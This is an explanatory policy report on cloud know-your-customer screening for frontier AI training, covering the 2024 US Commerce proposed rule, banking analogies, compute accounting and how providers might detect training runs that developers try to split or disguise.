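# Cloud customer screening when frontier AI training leaves the hyperscale clouds

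## What is cloud customer screening, and why does it depend on renting?

Cloud customer screening is a legal requirement that companies renting out computing power identify their customers, keep records about them and, in some versions, tell the government when a customer trains a very large AI model. It is usually called know-your-customer, or KYC, a term from banking. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind, which would have made American cloud companies identify their foreign customers. The idea appeals to governments because many AI developers rent the computers they train on, and the law can require the companies that rent them out to check who is using them.

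### Training runs and their size

The model behind a system such as ChatGPT or Claude is a very long list of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of words. In later stages, the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it according to how well it did. A training run is this whole process from start to finish, and a frontier training run produces a model at or near the limit of what AI can do at the time.

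All of this is arithmetic, and it runs on accelerators, which are chips built to do enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at the same time. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processors, or GPUs. One accelerator would need many thousands of years for a frontier run, so developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of them together. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so they need very fast links between them, and together they draw roughly as much power as a city. They are housed in data centers, buildings that supply the electricity, cooling and network connections.

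Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. They measure the speed of a chip in FLOP/s, or operations per second. A slow cluster that runs for a year can perform as many operations as a fast one that runs for a month. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), an early and detailed case for screening, sets a threshold in FLOP and describes hardware in FLOP/s.

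Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, has estimated that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. If an H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, a bit under half its rated speed, the run would need about 350 million chip-hours, or 100,000 chips running continuously for nearly five months. Newer models may well have needed more, but developers often publish too little for anyone to work it out. For some models, Epoch AI could only infer the training compute from their performance.

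Total training compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that longer training times account for about a third of the growth since 2018. If runs stop getting longer, developers could use more chips or spread one run over several clusters. Using several clusters matters for screening because a developer could rent them from different providers.

Developers use accelerators for more than training. They also run finished models to respond to users, which is called inference. Answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training took, but OpenAI has around a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between inference and a combined category of research and training. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments, and final training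 runs took the rest. A cloud provider therefore can't tell from the size of the bill alone whether a customer renting 100,000 accelerators is training a frontier model, testing ideas for the next one, or answering users' questions.

### Landlords, large and small, and owners

The legal term for the relevant kind of renting is infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. The provider supplies processing, storage or networks, and the customer runs software of its own choice on them, which can include software for training an AI model. That freedom separates IaaS from an ordinary online product such as a chatbot, whose customers also use a distant computer but can do only what the chatbot allows.

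Suppose a start-up opens an account with Amazon and rents 500 accelerators for a month. Amazon is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies, along with Microsoft and Google, whose general-purpose clouds also host web shops, payrolls and hospital records. The start-up might instead rent from CoreWeave, a specialized AI cloud, meaning a smaller provider that rents out mainly AI chips. The two deals look alike for screening purposes because in both, a separate company owns the machines and has a contract with the start-up.

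In-house training has no such contract because the developer and the hardware's owner belong to the same corporate group, as when Google DeepMind trains a model in Google's data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX, whose AI division now develops the Grok models, trains on its own machines but has also begun renting some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether each training run uses rented hardware than to sort companies into renters and owners.

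### How banks screen their customers

Proposals for screening cloud customers borrow heavily from the rules for US banks. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that enforces the rules against money laundering, lists four core duties in *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*. A bank must identify its customers and verify what they say, do the same for the people who own or control corporate customers, understand why each customer wants the account, and keep watching for suspicious transactions.

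Banks identify customers through a written Customer Identification Program (CIP), a term the 2024 cloud proposal reused unchanged. Under the regulation reproduced in eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is a person. It then checks these against documents, such as a passport or a company's articles of incorporation, or against outside sources, such as credit agencies. The bank needs only a "reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer", and its program must specify when to refuse or close an account because the bank cannot form that belief. The bank must also check customers against government lists of terrorists and keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes.

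A company's name is of little use if the company is a shell with no business of its own and a hidden owner. Banks therefore have to look for beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The rule covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the company and one person who controls it, so an investor with 24 percent and no control falls outside it. Since February 2026, banks no longer have to repeat these checks every time an existing corporate customer opens another account. FinCEN proposed in November to write that relief into the rule itself, and WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) supports the change, arguing that collecting the same facts again has little value.

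After an account opens, a bank may have to file two kinds of report. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank suspects, or has reason to suspect, that the money is criminal, that the customer is evading the rules, or that the transaction makes no sense for this customer and has no known explanation. The bank normally has 30 days to file, and it may not tell the customer. eCFR's *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* requires a separate report for any cash transaction of more than $10,000, whether or not the bank suspects anything.

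A fixed reporting threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. Splitting a sum to avoid the cash report is called structuring, and it is an offense even if the money was obtained legally. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual that US bank examiners work from, describes customers who break up deposits, or who turn cash into money orders in amounts under $10,000. This is illegal if the purpose is to avoid the report, but that purpose is hard to tell from account records. A customer who deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday may be structuring or may be depositing a restaurant's earnings. Under the manual, banks should look at the account's history and find out more before assuming that the customer is structuring.

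Banking's experience with enforcement is also relevant to computing. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting duties from 1972 to 1985, and banks largely ignored them. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply and customers grew more evasive. The financial-crime compliance system that has developed since then cost US institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022.

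The other is that inflation erodes a fixed threshold. The $10,000 figure has not changed since the Bank Secrecy Act began, as the Senate Banking Committee (2025) noted, while inflation has cut its value to roughly an eighth. A reporting requirement once meant for unusually large sums now covers the purchase of a used car. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in September 2026 that his department may raise the reporting thresholds, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

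### From bank accounts to accelerators

A cloud provider already does much of what a screening duty would ask. It has a contract with the customer, knows how many chips of which type the customer ordered and how they are networked, and bills for them by the hour. Egan and Heim point out that the provider can convert those billed hours into total FLOP without looking at the customer's code or data. The result is an upper bound, since chips spend part of their time waiting for one another, but it is enough to show who might be near a threshold. A regulator that wanted the same information directly from developers would have to find them first, and then trust or audit what they reported.

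The provider can also end a customer's access the same day it finds a problem, whereas a company that sells chips has no practical way to get them back if it learns the buyer lied. Egan and Heim build much of their argument on this ability, because it would let a government allow ordinary use of American chips from abroad and stop only the uses that worry it. They also expected the burden to be light, since in 2023 a threshold set at the size of the largest models would have affected only a few customers of a few providers.

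Developers could also use structuring, as bank customers do with cash, by opening accounts under several names or renting from several providers to keep each part of a training run below the reporting line. A training run is harder to split than cash, because chips in separate places have to exchange results over slower links. But a developer could also split the run over time, training for a month with one provider, then saving the half-finished model and continuing with another, so that neither provider would measure the whole run. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information, but warn that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other.

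Thresholds in FLOP go out of date much faster than thresholds in dollars. Egan and Heim proposed the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, as a possible threshold when that model was at the frontier. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that by December 2025 the largest data center could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month, and expected Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee, to more than double that within a year. A threshold that stays fixed soon covers many mid-sized projects, so the burden is no longer as light as it would have been in 2023. Egan and Heim therefore wanted government and industry to review the threshold regularly.

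A government could work on these design problems, but better identity checks do not help when a developer owns its machines. Such a developer opens no account and receives no bill for chip-hours, so there is nobody to carry out the checks, and no outside company can switch the machines off.

The comparison with banks is weakest here. Criminals with large amounts of cash usually want it in a bank eventually, because that makes it easier to use, so banks are a good place to look for them. But an AI developer needs a cloud only while renting suits it better than owning. Egan and Heim assumed that the amount of computing required made it "impractical for most AI designers and operators" to build and run their own data centers. That reasonably described most developers in 2023, though it never applied to Google. It also depends on cost and convenience, and new hardware can change both.

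Egan and Heim recognized this gap and suggested reading "compute provider" broadly enough to include companies that use large amounts of computing internally. Those companies would monitor themselves and keep the same records as a cloud provider, though Egan and Heim left the details to further research. Such a duty might be worth having, but it would no longer be customer screening, because the developer would be reporting on itself and the regulator would have no cloud provider's invoices to check the report against.

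## What would the 2024 US proposed rule have required, and of whom?

The Commerce Department proposed the US government's only detailed rule for screening cloud customers in January 2024, but it never took effect. The rule would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a very large AI model. Its definitions would have left out several kinds of frontier training, including some on rented machines.

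### A measure against hackers, with AI added later

The proposed rule began as a response to hacking. A hacker abroad can rent an American server cheaply, attack an American company from it, and move to another server before investigators find out who was paying. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, set out the proposal and its reasoning in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). BIS said that foreign resellers make the problem worse because they may not track who their customers are.

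President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. Section 1 required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which cloud providers verify the foreign persons who open or hold accounts. Section 2 provided for "special measures", meaning restrictions on accounts linked to hacking. The Department asked for public comments that September and received 21. It had still not proposed a rule when President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI in October 2023.

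Section 4.2(c) of the Biden order directed the Department to require a report whenever a foreign person uses an American cloud to train a large AI model that could help with hacking, and to bar providers from supplying foreign resellers that do not make the same reports. Section 4.2(d) required providers to ensure that their foreign resellers verify customers' identities.

The 2024 proposal would have implemented both orders. It would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of every foreign customer, even one renting a single small server. It would also have required them to report on a small number of very large training runs, and this second requirement depended on the Biden order.

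### Which companies would do the screening

The duties would fall on every "US IaaS provider". The proposed regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), counts even free trials as IaaS. It also covers virtual servers, which divide one physical machine among several customers, and "bare-metal" servers, which give one customer the whole machine. A developer's rental of tens of thousands of accelerators falls well within this definition.

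BIS wanted the definition broad. It explained that the term covers every service in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware the customer does not manage or control. This includes content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their readers, but it is less clear whether it includes colocation, where customers bring their own machines.

Under the proposed rule, a US IaaS provider is any US person that offers an IaaS product. A product is American if a US person owns it or if it operates on US territory. US persons include citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. American companies that resell another provider's computing would also count as providers. BIS estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The low figure includes only a core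 group of cloud providers, while the high one adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in census figures. BIS acknowledged that most of those resellers probably do not resell cloud services.

Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would be exempt. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is legally separate from its parent, and it is usually organized under the law of the country where it does business. Several commenters argued in 2021 that covering subsidiaries would go beyond Order 13984, and BIS accepted this. The exemption leaves a large gap, because a cloud company can often choose which of its companies owns the machines and signs the contract. The rule would cover an American hyperscaler's data center in Ireland if the US parent sold computing from it directly, but probably not if an Irish subsidiary owned the data center and dealt with the customers.

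A foreign reseller is a foreign person who has an account with a provider and uses it to sell computing to others. A foreign cloud company that buys its own chips and installs them in its own country is not a reseller, because it has no such account.

### What providers would collect and check

Like a bank, each provider would need a written Customer Identification Program (CIP) suited to its size and risks. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have to collect a name, an address, an email address, a telephone number and the means and source of payment, such as a credit card number or a cryptocurrency wallet. It would also have to record where the customer will use the service from, and the IP address, date and time of each login. Corporate customers would have to name their beneficial owners, with the same 25 percent ownership threshold that banks use. They would also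 have to name everyone with "substantial control" of the company, whereas a bank needs only one such person. BIS left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary.

Providers would then check this information to the same "reasonable belief" standard as banks. Their CIPs would have to set out when they would refuse an account, let an unverified customer use one under restrictions, or close one. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, compared with five years after closure for banks. They would also certify their programs to the Department every year and report how many foreign customers they had failed to verify.

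The rule would have exempted American customers from nearly all of this. A provider would have had to find out whether a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, using reasonable diligence to check any claim that they were. Once it was satisfied that they were, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. BIS's legal reason was that Order 13984 deals with foreign hackers and calls for verifying foreign persons. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computers, but because they are American companies, the government would normally have learned nothing about their training runs from the rule. A different section of Order 14110 covered American developers and cluster owners, who were to report for themselves.

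### Reports on training runs

A provider would have to report a "covered transaction" within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. The term includes any transaction by, for or on behalf of a foreign person that "results or could ..." in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful to hackers. The report would give the names of the customer and its ultimate owner, the estimated number of operations in the training run, the expected start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also cover any serious breaches in the previous four years and the security of the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training. The provider would have 15 days to answer any further questions from the Department. The customer would not need permission to train, and a report would not stop the run.

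BIS gave four examples of covered transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a sufficiently large model on an American provider's machines. In another, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in credits for its own cloud. The investor would have to report this if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. A transaction can also become reportable partway through, for instance if a model turns out to be more capable than the two companies expected when they signed.

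The duty to report depends on what the provider knows. BIS took its definition of "knowledge" from export control law, where the word includes awareness that something is highly probable, and where regulators can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids the facts. A provider that rented 50,000 accelerators to a foreign laboratory and deliberately did not ask what they were for could not avoid the duty by claiming ignorance. The proposal does not explicitly require providers to monitor what customers run, but the yearly certification would have to describe the tools that the provider uses to detect large training runs, so BIS evidently expected providers to have some.

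BIS did not settle how large a "large AI model" is. The definition starts from a "dual-use foundation model", which has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A cloud provider could not judge a model's performance at such tasks from outside, and nobody could judge it with confidence before training. In practice, whether a model counted would depend on technical conditions that the Department was to publish later. BIS suggested these might include the amount of computing used.

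Order 14110 contained a stopgap threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a single large cluster, and the training run for Grok 4 used about five times that many. BIS put no threshold of its own in the proposal, with good reason: thresholds in FLOP go out of date quickly, and the Department could have updated a separate notice more easily than the rule. But the omission left cloud companies commenting in 2024 on a reporting duty without knowing how many of their customers it would affect.

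### Restrictions, exemptions and penalties

The special measures would let the Secretary of Commerce forbid certain accounts or attach conditions to them. One type covers foreign countries where a significant number of people obtain American cloud services for hacking or offer services that hackers use. The other covers particular foreign persons with a record of doing so. A measure would last up to a year unless the Secretary extended it. BIS wrote in its explanation of the proposal that a determination would take effect 30 days after publication, but the proposed regulation gives providers at least 180 days.

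Both measures would have required evidence of malicious cyber activity, so the Secretary could not have used them against a foreign laboratory merely for training a very large model. The Department would have had two softer options after assessing a provider's compliance. It could have recommended steps to reduce the risk of foreigners training such models on the provider's machines, or reviewed particular transactions under its existing powers over technology supply chains.

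A provider could obtain an exemption from the CIP requirements by running an approved program against abuse. The program would have to look for and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Secretary would consult the Defense, Justice and Homeland Security departments and the Director of National Intelligence before granting an exemption, and could revoke it at any time. A hyperscaler with a strong security team might therefore avoid much of the identity paperwork. Exempt providers would still have to report training runs, so the government would still learn about their largest foreign AI customers.

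The civil penalty could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. On a $1 billion rental contract, the maximum would be $2 billion. A willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison. BIS's information and communications technology office, created in 2021, would have enforced the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*.

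### Four laboratories under the rule

If an American laboratory had rented 100,000 accelerators from an American hyperscaler for a training run well above any likely threshold, the proposed rule would have required the hyperscaler only to establish that the laboratory and its beneficial owners were US persons. The hyperscaler would not have had to file a training report, because the transaction was not for a foreign person.

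If one of the founders were a foreigner who lived abroad and owned 30 percent of the company, the hyperscaler would have to collect and verify that founder's details. This would not apply to a foreign founder living in California, since anyone located in the United States is a US person. It is unclear whether the founder's stake would also trigger a training report. The laboratory would still be a US person, but the report would have to name a customer's "foreign beneficial owner", which suggests that BIS had such cases in mind.

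BIS designed the rule for customers like a laboratory in Paris that signs the same contract with the same hyperscaler. The hyperscaler would have to verify the laboratory and its owners before opening the account. If it knew or had reason to know that the run met the technical conditions, it would also have to report to the Department within 15 days. Neither duty would apply if the laboratory instead signed with the hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary for machines that the subsidiary owns in Ireland, even though the laboratory would be using the same kind of chips from the same corporate group.

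The Paris laboratory could also go through a reseller in Singapore that has its own account with the American hyperscaler. The reseller would need its own CIP and would have to verify the laboratory's identity. It would have to report the training run to the hyperscaler within 15 days, and the hyperscaler would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. If the hyperscaler knew that the reseller had not corrected faults in its identity checks, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. If the reseller persistently failed to report training runs, the hyperscaler would have to suspend service.

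This arrangement depends heavily on the reseller's honesty. The hyperscaler can see that 100,000 of its accelerators are busy, but it may have to rely on the reseller to say who is using them. The reseller has a reason to cooperate, at least while it needs American cloud capacity, because it could lose its supply. If it bought accelerators and ran them in its own building in Singapore, it would no longer be a reseller and the rule would not apply to it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a separate export rule of November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing to Chinese companies. That rule would not cover a French customer.

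Finally, the Paris laboratory might buy its own accelerators and run them in a building it owns in Texas. The training would take place in the United States, but no company would be selling computing to the laboratory, so nobody would have a customer to identify or a transaction to report under the rule.

The laboratory might well own the site through a US subsidiary, which would be a US person. A lawyer could argue that the subsidiary provides computing to its French parent and is therefore a provider with a foreign customer. This argument gets some support from one of BIS's examples, in which an American company has to report a run because it trains a model for a foreign company, using machines in a third company's building. But the definition of an IaaS product refers to something "offered to a consumer", which is an odd description of a subsidiary working for its parent, and the proposal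 does not address the situation. Even if the argument succeeded, the report would come from the laboratory's own corporate group.

### The objections

Companies had raised many of their objections in 2021, and BIS answered them in its 2024 proposal. Most commenters expected substantial costs. Providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. BIS accepted that at least some providers would face new costs, but replied that each could design a program to fit its business, that American resellers could adopt their supplier's program, and that everyone would have about a year to comply.

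BIS estimated that a manager would need roughly two weeks to set up a CIP and another three to help foreign resellers with theirs. That is a small burden for a hyperscaler but a larger one for a small hosting company. BIS could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers have that information. Nearly all of this work comes from checking ordinary customers. A rule confined to very large training runs would have affected far fewer companies.

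The training reports also raised the question of how much a provider should have to find out for itself. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a group that represents companies running the internet's infrastructure, argued that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would be simple, and a customer knows more about its model than the provider does. But it would lose much of the benefit of involving a provider, which is that someone other than the developer does the checking. As a compromise, providers could rely on a certification unless they had reason to doubt it, such as a bill far too large for the model the customer described. BIS had asked commenters to suggest warning signs that could create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a large model, and those signs could also have given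 providers reason to doubt a certification.

Commenters wanted any data collection to be consistent with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and California's privacy law. BIS answered that the information was either not protected or exempt. That answer is rather brief for a rule that would have companies store foreign customers' payment details and login histories, and a European court might not have accepted it. BIS also proposed that providers limit access to the records, including among their own staff.

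Some commenters thought customer screening would fail because serious hackers know how to get around identity checks. BIS did not rebut this directly, but its proposed rule would have required providers to keep checking customers' details after an account opened and to update their methods as threats changed. The objection is strong for hackers, who need only a small server and a stolen credit card, but weaker for AI training, because renting 100,000 accelerators for months takes long negotiations and a great deal of money. A foreign developer trying to hide would more likely use a shell company with a plausible American owner, which a provider following the beneficial ownership rules would detect only if it investigated thoroughly enough.

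The rule's legal authority was also disputed. Banks must identify their customers under laws that Congress passed for that purpose, whereas the cloud rule would have rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a general law that lets the president regulate dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency. Critics doubted that the Act allowed the government to impose a permanent compliance system on a domestic industry. The government argued that the emergency concerned attacks from abroad and that the rule applied to foreign customers. A rule that covered American customers would probably have needed a new law, which helps explain why BIS left them out.

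Commenters also warned that foreign customers would move to foreign clouds, especially if they feared that a special measure might cut off their accounts. BIS responded that the Secretary would have to consider the competitive harm before imposing such a measure. The exclusion of foreign subsidiaries would also limit the loss of customers, since American companies could serve them through those subsidiaries, but those customers would then avoid the checks.

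Supporters could point out that other industries already had similar know-your-customer duties, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted when it announced the proposal. The rule would also have helped the government find out which Chinese companies were renting advanced chips from American clouds, but the government would have needed evidence of hacking or a separate legal power to stop them.

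### Where the rule stands in December 2026

The rule's two parts no longer have the same legal standing, because only one of the two executive orders behind them, Order 13984, appears to remain in force. On January 20, 2025, Executive Order 14148 revoked the other, Order 14110, which removed the instructions behind the training reports and the specific requirements for foreign resellers. In a notice of March 24, 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump continued the national emergency over hacking on which Order 13984 depends. The notice lists Order 13984 among the steps that presidents have taken under the emergency and mentions a revocation only for Order 14110.

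BIS has not issued a final rule and, as far as public records show, has not withdrawn the proposal. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in March 2025. BIS had classed it as a significant rule, and the White House normally reviews such rules before publication. On December 4, 2026, the cloud rule was not among the 187 entries in the government's public list of rules under review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*. The only BIS entry concerned equipment for separating lithium isotopes.

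The Commerce Department's published plans also show little sign of activity on the rule. Two summaries of the department's agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2025) and *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket* (2026), do not list it among planned, completed or withdrawn rules. This is weak evidence, because both summaries cover only rules that affect international trade. The 2025 agenda did include a planned rule on cloud and data center services, but it concerned suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries and would not have made American providers identify their customers.

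The proposal is therefore still formally pending, but there is no sign that BIS is working on it. BIS could probably still finalize the identity checks under Order 13984. To revive the reports on training runs, it would need a new order or a law from Congress, or it would have to persuade the courts that Order 13984, which was written about hackers in 2021, is broad enough to cover those reports.

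## What can a cloud provider find out about a customer's training run?

A cloud provider can identify a large customer and use the bill to estimate how much computation it has run. With some effort, the provider can probably also tell whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one. It normally can't see the customer's code or data, so it has to rely on what the customer says the model is for.

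### From an order for chips to a report

Egan and Heim's 2023 scheme applies to customers whose billed chip-hours amount to more FLOP than a set threshold. The provider would usually know in advance which customers would cross it, because an order worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team, and the customer has to specify how many chips it wants and how the provider should network them. For customers whose needs grow unexpectedly, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would cut off access for any customer that reached the threshold without having passed the identity checks.

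The checks resemble those for a bank's corporate customers but go further. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the nationality of every beneficial owner. It would also ask for an outline of how the computing will be used and check any company the customer sublets it to. It would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government and report any match. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, heavy data traffic with a country of concern, and being on the Entity List, which names foreign organizations subject to US export restrictions. Another is a request for far more computing than current leading models needed, but many honest frontier developers would also request that much, so it is a better reason to ask questions than to refuse service.

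The provider would keep checking whether the customer's use matched its stated purpose. The government could order the provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules. The 2024 proposed rule did not include this power over training runs.

### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer rents 50,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. The total is:

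50,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The training run exceeds 10²⁶ operations, the interim threshold in Executive Order 14110. The provider would issue the 50 percent warning on day 29 and the 80 percent warning on day 47, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 58. If the provider assumed that the chips ran at full rated speed, it would expect the customer to cross on day 24.

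*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of estimate compute accounting. A provider can base it on billing records and an assumed speed, as here, or measure how busy the chips are. The paper estimates that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent of their rated speed. That figure is too high, since about 38,000 would be enough at that speed.

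A customer's total compute also includes its experiments, and Egan and Heim estimate that the total may be two to four times what the final training run uses. In the example, the final run might then use only 0.4 to 0.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The provider would have to question the customer, or examine what the machines were doing, to find out whether there was anything to report.

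### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues want providers to take on four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, a provider would guard its buildings and networks to stop anyone from stealing a laboratory's model. Current defenses are probably good enough against opportunistic criminals, but not against hackers working for a government. As a record keeper, a provider would store data on who used which machines and when, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer.

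The other two roles require the provider to act on what it knows. If a laboratory said it had trained several small models and no large one, a provider acting as verifier would check this against the activity on its own machines. A provider acting as enforcer could refuse to supply the chips until the laboratory proved it had notified the government of a planned run.

All this assumes that the provider has no strong reason to protect its customer. Heim and colleagues worry about close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI and Amazon's with Anthropic, because both partners gain from rapid progress and could collude on false reports. They want more outside scrutiny of these partnerships. A separate provider may therefore not be independent, though it still keeps a second set of records.

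### What the provider cannot see

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and read companies' privacy policies to establish what providers already collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it helps establish | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, login locations | Yes | Who the customer is | Yes, with false details |
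| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The most computing the customer could have used | Hardly |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Whether the work looks like training | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Activity inside each chip | Some providers do | The same, more precisely | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, data, training settings | No | What the model is learning, and from what | It is already hidden |

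The last row matters most for judging danger. A model trained on virus genomes and one trained on novels can look much the same from outside. Order 14110 had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but a provider could not have checked a developer's answer about its training data without looking at the data. Providers' terms generally forbid that, except when the law compels them to look or they need access to keep the machines running.

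Confidential computing might allow some checks without such access. The processor isolates the customer's code and data so that even the provider cannot read them, and it can issue a signed statement about the program it is running. The customer could use such statements to prove a single fact, such as that it did not train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. The H100 and recent Intel and AMD processors have the basic features. But in 2024 Heim and colleagues found that work on proving facts about training was at an early stage, and one published method still required the developer to share sensitive data. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate of two to four years to build the necessary technology into chips and servers. Until then, confidential computing mainly reduces what a provider can see.

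### Telling training from inference

Training leaves physical traces that inference does not. During inference, a model only runs forward, from input to output, to answer a user. Training starts with the same forward pass, but the software then works backward through the model to calculate how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, and updates the weights. In a large cluster, the chips exchange results at each training step, so their power use rises and falls together, roughly once a second.

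Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a chip's ordinary health readings are enough to detect hidden training. They took nine readings a second apart, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the software to catch them. It detected at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips, even when it had not been trained on that disguise.

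The software did worse against an attacker who had studied an earlier version of it. One trick was to train for four seconds across the boundary between two five-second measurement periods, so that other work filled most of each period. Against new tricks of this type, the detection rate fell to between 43 and 87 percent. A frontier run should be harder to hide because its chips exchange far more data, but the largest tests used only eight chips, so these figures do not prove it.

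False alarms could be as much of a problem. The software wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training. If a provider judged each 30-second stretch of activity separately, it would get about 90 false alarms a day for each chip running inference, so it would have to look for a pattern over hours or days before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high, given the harm a mistaken report to a regulator could do to a customer.

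Rahman and Tajdari also assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, while the provider controls the operating system. On bare-metal servers the customer runs all the software and might be able to falsify the readings, but the provider would still control the network and the power supply. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy using only a current sensor clamped around the power cables of one H200, a newer Nvidia chip.

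The hardest disguise to detect was training only a small add-on to the model and mixing this with a lot of inference. Detection succeeded 48 to 88 percent of the time, or at least 98 percent with an added rule that looks for the brief dip in power when the weights change. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a customer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chip-hours for the same training. Those hours would appear on the bill, and the customer would reach a FLOP threshold sooner.

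The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may come to look more alike. They are already hard to tell apart in the later stages of training, when a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, because generating the attempts is inference. A provider might correctly classify most of the work as inference and still miss that the customer was improving a frontier model.

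### Splitting a run between providers

The developer in the earlier example could stay below the threshold by renting 25,000 chips from each of two providers for the same 90 days. Each provider would count about 0.78 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would trigger the 50 percent warning but not the 80 percent one.

The slow links between separate clusters matter less than they did, because newer training methods let each cluster work alone for longer. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on machines that synchronized only once every 38 minutes. The paper concludes that splitting a run across clusters has become much more feasible, but describes the likelihood of anyone trying it as uncertain. Seferis and Fist note that early experiments with these methods used only four servers of eight chips each, far fewer than a frontier run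 needs.

Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that evasion would be impractical for another reason. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing as the last, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. The argument holds for a run ten times the size of the threshold, but a run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only two providers.

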